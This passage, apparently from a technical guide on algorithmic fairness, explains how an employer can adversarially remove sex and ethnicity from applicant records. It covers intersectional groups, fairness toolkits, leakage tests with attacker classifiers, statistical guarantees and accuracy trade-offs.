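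Weighting adds noise. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 160 for this table, so the weighted averages are about as noisy as those from 160 equally weighted applicants. The adversary may also memorise the ten members of E, because each counts as much as 70 members of A. The encoder would then alter those ten records so that the memorised answers no longer work, without learning what distinguishes the group in general. Dropping records until all groups are the same size would be worse, since it would leave only 50 applicants.

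*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that reweighting helps, although it measured a model's decisions and not leakage. The study trained models to label tweets as happy or sad, with the two dialects as the protected groups, and varied the mix of the training data. In one series, 90% of the tweets were happy, and the rarest combination of dialect and sentiment made up as little as 1% of the data. Weighting each tweet by the inverse frequency of its combination gave some of the best balances of accuracy and fairness, and fairness barely changed with the mix, while adversarial training was more sensitive to it. But 1% of a large collection of tweets is far more than ten people. Methods that took account of both sentiment and dialect were also less effective on a task with many possible outcomes.

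The employer could also merge D and E into one group of 40. That reduces the noise, but opposite patterns in D and E may cancel out, as with age bands.

### Sex and ethnicity together

Removing sex and ethnicity separately does not guarantee that nobody can predict their combination. Take a version of the applicants table with 250 people in each of four combinations, and look at the share living in the northern postcode zone:

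| | Group A | Other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 70% | 30% |
| Men | 30% | 70% |

Half of the women live in the north, as do half of the men, half of group A and half of the others. An adversary for sex and another for ethnicity can therefore do no better than chance. If the employer listed the two attributes separately, LEACE would leave the zone unchanged, because neither attribute covaries with it. Yet a shortlist of all northerners includes 70% of the women in group A and only 30% of the other women. This resembles an interaction between ordinary columns, except that here the protected attributes combine.

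An adversary that predicts which of the four combinations an applicant belongs to is right 35% of the time instead of 25%, so it detects the leak. Independence from the combination also guarantees independence from sex and from ethnicity. But the number of combinations multiplies with each added attribute. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten, and adding four age bands makes 40. If 40% of group E are women, the group has four women, or about one per age band.

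There is a way to cover all combinations without an output for each. One adversary predicts sex from the altered record, and a second predicts ethnicity from the altered record and the applicant's true sex. By the chain rule for entropy,

H(sex, ethnicity | Z) = H(sex | Z) + H(ethnicity | Z, sex),

so the lowest losses of the two adversaries add up to the lowest loss of a single adversary for all combinations. In the example, the second adversary would be right 70% of the time. This saves outputs and lets the network share what it learns across combinations, but it does not create more data about the four women in group E.

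Correcting for one attribute can also harm people who differ in another attribute that the employer has not considered. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this the debiasing paradox. In its example, being a woman and caring for children may each lower a person's pay. A correction based on sex alone may disadvantage men who care for children or women who don't.

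### When people can choose several categories

Many forms let people tick more than one ethnic category. The US federal standard comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and its current version applies to federal statistics and civil rights compliance reporting, among other things. OMB (2024) sets seven minimum categories:

- White
- Asian
- Hispanic or Latino
- Black or African American
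- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Middle Eastern or North African

People answer a single question and may select all the categories that apply. If there are seven categories and people must select at least one, there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible answers. A table of 1,000 applicants would average about eight per answer, but most answers would have far fewer because most people would select only one or two categories.

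OMB suggests three ways to present such data, and each corresponds to a different adversary:

| Presentation | Adversary | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count everyone who ticked a box, alone or with others | seven yes-or-no classifiers | may miss combinations |
| List the common combinations separately | one classifier with a category per combination | rare combinations have few members |
| Put everyone with several ticks in one group | one classifier with eight categories | hides differences within that group |

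OMB warns that the single multiracial group could absorb more than half of all people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native. The seven yes-or-no classifiers are a better starting point, because each box is effectively a separate attribute. Seven outputs cover all 127 combinations if each classifier also receives the true answers for the earlier boxes, as with sex and ethnicity.

An employer cannot test for leakage about a group that its records do not distinguish. The category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin is new, and Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, notes that government surveys do not yet offer it. The Census Bureau still classifies people who report such an origin as White. Estimates of the group's size for 2024 range from 3.1 million people, if it is defined by ancestry alone, to 5.2 million,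 if the definition includes other factors such as birthplace and language.

The future of these categories is uncertain. Existing federal forms must follow the standard by March 2029. In March, OMB (2026) extended the deadline for agencies' plans by a year, to March 2027, but left the other deadlines unchanged. *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, an OMB web page last revised in April 2026, still lists the seven categories. But in September, Wang's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported a proposal to stop asking about race in the census.

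### Experiments on combined attributes

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, compared three ways of defining the groups. With four two-valued attributes, there are:

- 8 groups if each attribute counts separately (women, men, and so on);
- 16 groups if every person belongs to exactly one full combination;
- 80 overlapping groups if a combination may involve any number of the attributes, from one to all four.

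They used the definitions with two methods. The first was INLP, the repeated linear projection, which returns a representation and here used one yes-or-no classifier per group. With 80 groups, each round removed 80 dimensions, and after four rounds the representation was much less useful for the main task. They therefore removed only the main direction the classifiers shared in each round, which worked much better. The second method returns only a model, trained under constraints that keep each group's true positive rate close to the overall rate.

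One task was to detect hate speech in about 33,000 tweets, with the author's sex, age, race and location as the attributes. The other was to tell nurses from surgeons in about 20,000 short biographies, with sex and the wealth of the person's country as the attributes. The table shows the largest gap between any overlapping group's true positive rate and the overall rate, in percentage points. The researchers chose the fairest version of each method that lost no more than 10% of its performance on validation data.

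| Groups used in training | Hate speech, INLP | Hate speech, constraints | Occupation, INLP | Occupation, constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 33.8 | 33.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Each attribute separately | 24.2 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 10.2 |
| Full combinations | 25.8 | 17.2 | 31.3 | 11.0 |
| Overlapping groups | 19.9 | 15.0 | 22.4 | 13.7 |

Using overlapping groups gave the smallest worst-case gap in three of the four columns. The exception was the occupation task with constraints, where treating each attribute separately worked slightly better. On hate speech, overlapping groups gave the constrained model its smallest worst-case gap, but its average gap was lowest with separate attributes, at 3.1 points compared with 4.7 for overlapping groups.

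These results concern error rates and do not show how well an attacker could recover a person's sex and race from the representation. The largest of 80 gaps is also likely to come from a small group, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Nicollier and colleagues more recently reached a similar conclusion with representations of face photographs. They tried to hide sex and whether the person looked young, while still predicting whether annotators had labelled the person attractive. When they tried to hide only sex, the disparity in error rates fell from 31.4% to 6.5%, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.7%. When they added the second attribute, matching all four combinations to the common target reduced disparities that remained after matching each attribute separately. They warn that the method needs enough people in every combination. It skips any group with fewer than two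 members in a batch, so it would skip group E in the applicants table in over 60% of batches of 128. A second penalty, computed on the whole batch, makes up for some of the noise.

Adding up corrections for single attributes can increase bias. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) removed the sum or average of the gender bias and racial bias directions from word embeddings, which left them with more combined gender and racial bias than before. Combining the directions non-linearly worked best, including against directions derived from word lists written for the combined groups.

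Perfect fairness scores for combined groups deserve some suspicion. *APFEx* (2025) presents a training method that balances accuracy against several fairness measures. On one dataset, every version of the method for combined groups had zero disparity, an accuracy of exactly 68.5% and no variation between runs. A model that gives everyone the same answer would produce this pattern. An employer who sees such a result should first check whether the model still distinguishes between applicants.

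### What the software accepts

The best-known open-source tools implement Zhang and colleagues' method, so they return a model and leave the applicants table as it was.

The toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) contains two versions of the adversarial method. The original class takes a set of privileged groups and a set of unprivileged ones. An employer with five ethnic groups might name A as privileged and the other four as unprivileged, but that can hide large differences among the four. Suppose B has 200 applicants and C, D and E have 100 between them. Half of group A live in the north, along with a quarter of B and everyone in C, D and E. Half of the 300 unprivileged applicants are then northerners, the same share as in group A. A shortlist of all the northerners would satisfy demographic parity between the two sets, although it selects 25% of B and 100% of C, D and E. The class also has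 a function that returns a "transformed dataset", which contains the model's predictions, not cleaned columns.

The second version, written to work with the scikit-learn library, accepts several attributes. According to the AIF360 documentation, this version considers all combinations of their values and by default uses every protected attribute in the dataset. This default is risky. If the employer marks sex, ethnicity and exact age as protected, the 1,000 applicants could be split among as many as 440 combinations of two sexes, five ethnic groups and 44 ages. Naming the attributes explicitly and grouping age into bands first is safer. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, describes the method in version 0.6.1 of the toolkit as suitable for tabular data with yes-or-no outcomes.

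The other widely used library, Fairlearn, accepts one attribute with two values, one with several categories, or one or more numbers. It uses a K-way adversary with cross-entropy for several categories and the squared error for numbers. It does not combine attributes, so if the employer supplies sex and ethnicity as two columns of zeros and ones, the adversary predicts each separately and would miss the pattern in the example with four combinations. To protect the combination, the employer has to create a single column with values such as "woman, group A".

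According to Fairlearn's guide *Adversarial Mitigation*, the library treats attributes stored as whole numbers or text as categories, but those stored as decimals as continuous values. If ethnic groups are stored as 1.0 to 5.0, it could therefore use a regressor, which treats group 2.0 as lying between 1.0 and 3.0. Storing the groups as text avoids this.

Even with two groups, the tool needs tuning. The guide's example uses the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. In the first attempt, the selection rates for men and women differed by 49 percentage points. The gap fell to 13 points after changes to the network, the step size and the adversary's weight. The guide recommends small networks, slow training and frequent checks on validation data.

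The research library fairlib offers a wider choice of methods. Its list of *Built-in Debiasing Methods* includes ordinary adversarial training, training with several adversaries kept different from one another, INLP and reweighting. To produce an altered dataset, the employer would still have to build the encoder with a general neural-network library. Giving the adversary K outputs and weighting its loss by group takes only a few more lines of code.

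## Testing what a new classifier can still recover

The adversary's low final score is weak evidence that the altered table hides sex, because the adversary may lag behind the encoder. The employer can get better evidence by training new models, called attackers, to predict sex from the encoder's finished output.

### The test, step by step

1. Freeze the encoder. If the released table will contain rounded values, round them now.
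2. Split the data afresh into training records for the attackers, comparison records for choosing among them, and test records for the final score. The test records should not have helped to train the encoder either.
3. Train several kinds of attacker from scratch, such as a logistic regression, a random forest, a kernel classifier and neural networks larger than the adversary. Standardise the columns first, because an encoder can shrink a difference without removing it.
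4. Tune each attacker's settings and choose the strongest attacker on the comparison records.
5. Measure its balanced accuracy on the test records, and report it next to the chance level with a margin of error.

Running the same attackers on the original table is a useful check, because they should succeed there. If they reach only 55% accuracy where occupation alone allows 75%, their failure on the altered table is weak evidence that sex has been removed. They should also fail on a copy in which the sexes are shuffled. If they don't, the procedure probably contains a mistake.

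The separate comparison records reduce the risk of mistaking luck for recovered information. If ten attackers guess independently at random on the same 1,000 applicants, the best will still score about 52.4% on average.

Using different kinds of attacker can change the result completely. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, attacked three adversarial methods on Adult, with sex as the attribute. These are the balanced accuracies:

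| Method | Attackers like the adversary | Other attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial forgetting (a gate filters the representation) | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Roy and Boddeti's maximum entropy | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR (the adversary's loss matches a fairness measure) | 72.1% | 84.6% |

LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer of 8 units, and the attacker that recovered the protected attribute had three layers of 200 units. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the representation was enough for an attacker to recover the attribute. The maximum-entropy result is the most worrying, because an employer who tested only attackers like the adversary would have reported perfect removal.

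### How many records the test needs

Suppose a test set of 1,000 applicants is half women and half men, and an attacker correctly predicts the sex of 52% of them. The standard error for guessing is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the attacker's true accuracy runs from 48.9% to 55.1%, so this result cannot be distinguished from the 50% expected from guessing.

For a margin of m either way, the number of records needed is

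n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m².

| Test records | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 300 | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 2,400 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

Even 2,400 records would reveal a true accuracy of 52% only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 4,900.

These margins matter for decisions because the gap in selection rates can be as large as twice the amount by which the best attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. An accuracy of 55.1% would allow a gap of 10 points. A measured accuracy of 52% on 1,000 applicants is compatible with both no gap and a gap of that size.

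The employer needs cross-validation to use all 1,000 applicants as test records, training a new encoder and new attackers each time a different part of the table is held out. This tests the training procedure rather than one encoder. The formula also assumes that records are independent, so a thousand tweets by ten people provide much less evidence than a thousand tweets by a thousand people.

### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

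Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to label tweets while an adversary tried to predict a protected attribute of the author. The attributes were race, with dialect as a proxy, sex, and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over). One task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using emojis as labels and then deleting them, and the other was to tell whether a tweet mentioned another user. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

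The encoder turned each tweet into a representation, which went to a classifier and an adversary with one hidden layer each. Gradient reversal trained the encoder to hinder the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. These were its accuracies:

| Task | Attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
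| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed between 16% and 59% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. The rest remained even though the adversary's own accuracy had stayed around 50% in every case, which suggested that nothing was left to find.

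They then tried to strengthen the adversary:

- **Size.** They raised the number of hidden units from 300 to as many as 8,000. This helped with sex and age but not with race.
- **Weight.** They varied the adversary's weight between half and five times the standard value. At five times, the network no longer learned the sentiment task. The same weight gave the best result for age, 53.2%.
- **Number.** Five adversaries at once gave the best results for race on the sentiment task (54.8%) and for sex (54.1%). With ten, the main task could not be trained.

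Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it more layers and combining the successful changes did not help further. When sentiment and dialect were linked in the data, the attacker reached 60.6% after standard adversarial training. Using five adversaries lowered this to 58.6%, but every other change that still allowed the main task to be learned raised it, by up to 10 points.

Overfitting alone does not explain why race could still be recovered, because the encoder had not removed it even from the tweets it was trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on nine tenths of those tweets and tested them on the rest, the attackers still reached accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the accuracy for race on the sentiment task was 59.7%, higher than the original 56.0%.

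### Whether the signal carries over to new data

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) that this experiment had not shown that the representations were biased. An attacker may learn a quirk of one sample, such as a word that happens to be common among its older users. The data on sex and age came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each.

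They repeated the experiment for sex and age with test tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the same attackers, without retraining them, to other texts:

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Sex, no adversary | Sex, with adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
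| Another set of tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Most of the signal disappeared outside the original collection, even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 people the tweets whose authors' sex the attackers had identified most confidently. They could not reliably tell the men's tweets from the women's.

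This is a good reason to distrust the figures for sex and age, but it does not refute the original finding. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the leakage was largest. Some signal still carried over after adversarial training, with the attackers scoring 52.6% on the sex of the 100 new authors and 55.1% on the age of bloggers. Because the attackers were not retrained, their failure on hotel reviews shows only that the cues from Twitter do not work there. A new attacker trained on the reviews might have found other cues. Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the data are biased or whether adversarial training works.

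The right test depends on how the employer will use the altered table. If the employer shares it, a recipient who knows the sex of half the applicants can use patterns specific to that table to guess the sex of the rest, so those patterns count as leakage. If the employer only uses the table to train a model that will rank next year's applicants, the patterns that carry over to new applicants matter most, and the employer should also test the attackers on new applicants.

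### Later evidence

An adversarially trained encoder can still leak the attributes it was trained to hide. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity and to hide sex, tissue, laboratory platform and source dataset. They updated the adversary five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder, which should have reduced the adversary's lag behind the encoder. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the attributes during training, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them. A larger adversary weight usually lowered the logistic regression's balanced accuracy, though not steadily. Logistic regression is one of the weakest classifiers for this test, so the full leakage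 may have been larger.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest evaluation in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They tested eight methods on six datasets, with 15 random splits of each dataset and 11 settings of the weight on fairness. To try to recover the protected attribute, they used automated model search, which tries many kinds of model and tunes each one. They trained about 225,000 models and ran the search 110,000 times.

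At high weights, the methods that add randomness to the representation or round it to a few values mostly brought the attacker down to chance. Methods that do neither, including adversarial training with gradient reversal, left it well above chance at many or all weights. On COMPAS, the adversarial method's decisions were among the fairest, but the attacker could still recover the protected attribute from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues note that a weak final classifier can treat the groups alike even if no information about the protected attribute has been removed from the representation.

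They also offer a proof that such leakage is unavoidable when each layer of the encoder is one-to-one, meaning that different records always get different outputs. Suppose the encoder changes the nurse column to 0.501 for nurses and 0.500 for everyone else. The values are almost equal, but they still identify every nurse. The theorem does not cover layers that give a column a weight of exactly zero, which makes records that differ only in that column identical. But training in small steps may only bring values close together, so the problem is real in practice. Rounding the altered table is an easy precaution.

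### From failed attacks to guarantees

A failed attack gives only a lower limit on leakage, which a better attacker may raise.

The employer can test for dependence without a classifier by computing a measure such as HSIC or maximal correlation between the altered records and the attribute, then shuffling the attribute 999 times and recomputing the measure each time. If the original value is among the 50 highest of the 1,000 values, the employer can reject independence at the 5% level. A value outside the top 50 does not prove independence, because a larger sample may reveal dependence that a smaller one missed, as it did for Simai and colleagues.

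Someone who releases a table for any use needs an upper limit on how well any later classifier can recover the protected attribute. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) obtains one by allowing its encoder only a few different outputs. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation.

Suppose there are two cells, and 52% of the 400 women and 48% of the 600 men in a new sample of applicants fall into cell 1. A later model can distinguish applicants only by their cell, so the gap between its selection rates for women and men cannot exceed the difference between these shares. That difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of 6.3. The employer can therefore be 95% confident that no model will produce a gap above about 10 points. With 100 cells, each would hold about ten applicants, so the limit would be too loose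 to be useful.

Jovanović and colleagues require a practical guarantee to hold with high probability for the actual, finite sample, whatever the data's distribution or the later model, and to give a limit below 100 points on real data. Adversarial training does not meet these requirements, because nobody can compute how well the best possible attacker would do against an ordinary neural encoder.

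#### Fair normalizing flows

Balunović and colleagues make that computation possible with a different kind of encoder. A normalizing flow is an invertible function built so that one can compute how much it stretches or compresses the data at each point. They train one flow f for women and another for men, and try to give the two groups' representations the same distribution. If p(x) is the density of original records in a group, the density of its representations is given by

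log p_Z(z) = log p(x) + log |det(∂x/∂z)|, where x = f⁻¹(z).

The best attacker then needs no training and predicts the sex with the higher density at each z. Del Barrio and colleagues' formula for the lowest possible error rate gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2 for this attacker, where Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two groups' representations.

For categories, the method sorts the values by frequency within each group and matches them in that order. With the original occupations, this gives:

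| Code | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nurses, 60% | Engineers, 60% |
| 2 | Clerks, 25% | Clerks, 30% |
| 3 | Engineers, 15% | Nurses, 10% |

Δ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which lowers the best attacker's balanced accuracy from 75% to 52.5%. But code 1 now means "nurse" for a woman and "engineer" for a man, so it is useless for filling a nursing job. Balunović and colleagues can limit such damage by matching values separately within each group of records that share a predicted outcome.

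The guarantee holds for the estimated densities, which may differ from the true ones. If each group's estimate is off by a total variation distance of up to ε/2, the true Δ can be higher by up to ε. This error is hard to bound in practice. Δ also has to be estimated from a sample. By their formula, estimating it to within 0.04 (2 points of accuracy) with 95% confidence takes about 5,500 records from each group. On Adult, the computed limit was 61.1% and the trained attacker reached 59.6%, so the estimated densities were apparently good enough.

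Balunović and colleagues developed their method only for attributes with two values. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, object that it requires knowing every new person's protected attribute and a separate flow for each group.

#### A statistical test with a chosen risk

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose a limit ε on the gap in selection rates and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it. Their method, published in October 2025, sets aside a tenth of the training records. It trains an encoder on the rest, then a separate adversary, and tests the result as follows:

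1. Pair women with men at random among the records set aside.
2. In each pair, subtract the adversary's answer for the man from its answer for the woman, counting "woman" as 1 and "man" as 0.
3. Use Student's t-distribution to compute an interval that contains the true average difference with probability 1 − δ.
4. Take the end of the interval farther from zero, ignoring its sign, as the upper limit on the gap. If it is at most ε, return the encoder. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found".

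The method does not test another encoder on the same records, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

A tenth of the records in the applicants table would contain about 40 women, which gives 40 pairs. Even if the adversary answered at random and the average difference were zero, the upper limit at δ = 0.1 would be about 0.19, so the employer could not certify a gap smaller than about 19 points.

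The guarantee assumes that the records are independent draws from the same population, that there are enough pairs for the t-interval, and that the adversary is the best possible one. The last assumption is the weakest. An adversary that gives everyone the same answer produces a difference of zero in every pair and an interval of zero width, so any encoder would pass. Luo and colleagues approximate the best adversary with a separately trained network, so in practice the method is closer to a well-run attack with a proper margin of error than to a bound on every later classifier. They also tried a bound that does not need the best adversary, but it was too loose to be practical.

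For K groups, the method computes K² intervals, one for the probability of each answer in each group. Each interval has a δ/K² risk of being wrong, so the total risk stays below δ. For each answer, the method subtracts the lowest lower bound from the highest upper bound, and the largest of these differences is the limit. With five ethnic groups and δ = 0.1, each of the 25 intervals needs 99.6% confidence. The records set aside would include about one member of group E, too few for any interval.

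Luo and colleagues tested this version on 195,000 Californian census records with five categories of marital status, the smallest of which had about 3,900 people. The limits ranged from 16 to 48 points. On this dataset and two others, the gap stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended at δ = 0.1. Several competing methods met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but the gaps it could guarantee were often several times larger.

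### Choosing the test for the problem

No single attacker finds every kind of leak, so the employer should choose tests to suit the attribute and the relations in the table:

| Problem | Attacker or test that would expose it | What could miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-linear relation | Neural network or kernel classifier on standardised columns | Logistic regression |
| Interaction | Random forest and neural network on whole records, plus counts for pairs and groups of three columns | Tests of one column at a time |
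| Continuous attribute | HSIC or maximal correlation with exact age, compared with shuffled ages; regressors for age and for its squared distance from the average | A regressor for age alone, or a single set of bands |
| Many categories | K-way classifier with equally weighted groups, with leakage reported for each group and combination | Plain accuracy |

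## What successful removal costs and what it leaves unfair

If the altered applicants table really is independent of sex, every model that uses only this table selects the same share of women and men. This limits the models' accuracy if the outcome that the employer wants to predict differs between the sexes.

### A lower limit on errors

Suppose the employer once hired everyone in the table and recorded 360 of the 600 men (60%) and 80 of the 400 women (20%) as successful. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a yes-or-no prediction satisfies demographic parity, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their success rates, here 40 percentage points.

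The derivation is short. Let r be the share of each group that the model predicts to succeed. Since 60% of the men succeeded, the model is wrong about at least |0.6 − r| of them. In the same way, it is wrong about at least |r − 0.2| of the women. The sum is

|0.6 − r| + |r − 0.2| ≥ 0.4,

because going from 0.2 to 0.6 by way of r cannot be shorter than going directly.

| Predicted to succeed | Errors about men, at least | Errors about women, at least | Total, at least |
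| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of each group | 240 (40%) | 0 | 240 |
| 40% of each group | 120 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 200 |
| 60% of each group | 0 | 160 (40%) | 160 |

The total is lowest when all the errors concern women, because they are the smaller group. An employer who looks only at overall accuracy may therefore choose the model that is worst for women.

Any remaining leakage lowers the limit by the total variation distance between the two groups' altered records. When the best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of 55%, this distance is 0.1, so the error rates must add up to at least 30 points.

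Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn more than $50,000. Under full parity, the error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. They trained a network to predict high incomes, with an adversary that received its last hidden layer. These are the results in percentage points:

| Adversary's weight | Sum of the two error rates | Difference between them | Gap in predicted high incomes |
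| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Even the untreated network's error was above the minimum set by the limit, so the limit did not make any of the increase necessary. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added 2 points of error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 6.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. The limit matters more for outcomes that a model could otherwise predict very accurately.

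The difference between the two error rates barely changed, although Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing. They prove an upper limit on this difference. The limit depends on how unpredictable the outcome is, how much the groups' records differ, and how often the best prediction for the same record differs between the groups. But the limit is never below the gap in recorded outcomes, so it guarantees nearly equal error rates only if women and men had nearly equal recorded outcomes.

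All these errors are disagreements with the records, which may be wrong. Suppose 40% of both sexes actually did well, but managers overrated 120 men and underrated 80 women. A model that was right about everyone would still disagree with the records about 20% of each group. Čevora gives a reason to distrust such records. Companies often train models on managers' past hiring decisions, because performance is hard to evaluate and known only for the people they hired. The employer has to decide how far to trust its records before treating lower accuracy as a disadvantage of removing the attribute.

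### When the attribute almost determines the outcome

A second limit applies to the information that an altered record can hold about the outcome. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S).

I(Z; Y) is how much knowing the altered record Z reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y. I(Z; S) is how much it reduces uncertainty about the protected attribute S, and is zero after complete removal. H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows only the person's sex.

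The proof has two steps. First, Z contains no more information about Y alone than about Y and S together, and the information about both equals I(Z; S) + I(Z; Y | S). Second, I(Z; Y | S) cannot exceed H(Y | S), because Z cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than remains once S is known.

For the 600 men and 400 women, the limit after complete removal is as follows:

| Success rates, men and women | Uncertainty about success | Most that the altered record can remove |
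| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 20% | 0.686 | 0.604 (88%) |
| 90% and 10% | 0.680 | 0.325 (48%) |
| 99% and 1% | 0.674 | 0.056 (8%) |
| 100% and 0% | 0.673 | 0 |

In the last row, predicting success is the same task as predicting sex, so removing all information about sex reduces predictions of success to guesses. Obliviator's loss of accuracy on tweets whose sentiment was closely tied to dialect fits this pattern.

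Li and colleagues tested six existing methods, which return models or representations, on training data in which the protected attribute and the label always matched. In one set of face photographs, all the blond people were women and all the others were men. On test photographs with equal numbers of each combination of sex and hair colour, the untreated network recognised blond hair with 66.1% accuracy and the six methods with between 63.2% and 66.8%. None of them reduced the estimated information about sex by more than 3.5%. On the Adult dataset, with sex and income tied in the same way, all the methods scored about 50% and were almost always wrong about people who broke the pattern.

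The methods therefore failed to remove the attribute at all. Li and colleagues suggest that the training objectives gave too much weight to accuracy. Earlier studies missed this problem because they tested weaker links. In a common test with coloured digits, they varied the colours enough that colour did not fully reveal the digit. As the link became stronger, every method's advantage over an untreated network shrank and then disappeared. Li and colleagues warn that such strong links are more likely in small datasets, which is relevant to a table of 1,000 people.

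In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models and found a similar weakness with age. They chose the age cut-off in the Adult dataset so that the disadvantaged group made up 6% of high earners and 36% of everyone else. Accuracy and fairness fell for every method, and by more than when the group was merely rare. Moving the cut-off also changed who belonged to the group, so the link between age and income may not explain the whole drop. But they found the same pattern with images of digits, where they could vary the link between the attribute and the label without changing the attribute.

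### Čevora's universal definition of fairness

To avoid choosing among rival definitions of fairness, Čevora defines it as the absence of detectable bias in the data, and calls this definition universal.

The practical case for removing the protected attribute from the data is strong. The same altered table can be used for every later analysis, and the analysts don't have to write their own loss functions. The employer also doesn't need reliable records of outcomes, which Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give as a reason why many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity.

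Protecting every later use loses information. As with the conditional autoencoder, a record independent of the protected attribute S can keep at most H(X | S), and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that this maximum may be unachievable. For the original occupation column, the maximum is 84% of the information, but an encoder that receives only occupation and applies a fixed rule has to merge all three occupations, which keeps none of it.

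The more serious objection is that independence enforces demographic parity, which can conflict with equal error rates. Let p be a group's success rate, t the share of its successful members whom the model selects, and f the share of its unsuccessful members whom it selects. The group's selection rate is

t × p + f × (1 − p).

If t and f are the same for women and men, the selection rates differ by (t − f) × (the difference in p). With success rates of 60% and 20%, the selection rates are equal only if t = f, meaning that successful and unsuccessful people are equally likely to be selected.

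Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank. Among its mortgage applicants, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. In one scenario, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies both parity and equal error rates, but it is no better than random selection at finding applicants who would repay.

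If the employer instead shortlists 40% of each sex as accurately as possible, the result is:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful people shortlisted | 240 of 360 (67%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Unsuccessful people shortlisted | 0 of 240 (0%) | 80 of 320 (25%) |

The shortlist leaves out a third of the successful men but includes every successful woman. Those men have a reasonable complaint if the records are accurate, but if managers underrated women, the shortlist may correct an injustice. A defender of Čevora could therefore argue that error rates rely on records that may themselves be biased. This is a good argument for parity in some cases, but it depends on how the records were produced, so it doesn't show that parity is the right definition of fairness everywhere. Bargh and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing the groups' outcome rates before enforcing parity.

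Čevora concedes that his method can make things worse for disadvantaged groups, because it also removes positive discrimination, which may help to break cycles of deprivation. Suppose the employer adds five points to the test scores of women returning from a career break. An adversary would use the higher scores to predict sex, so the encoder would learn to remove the added points.

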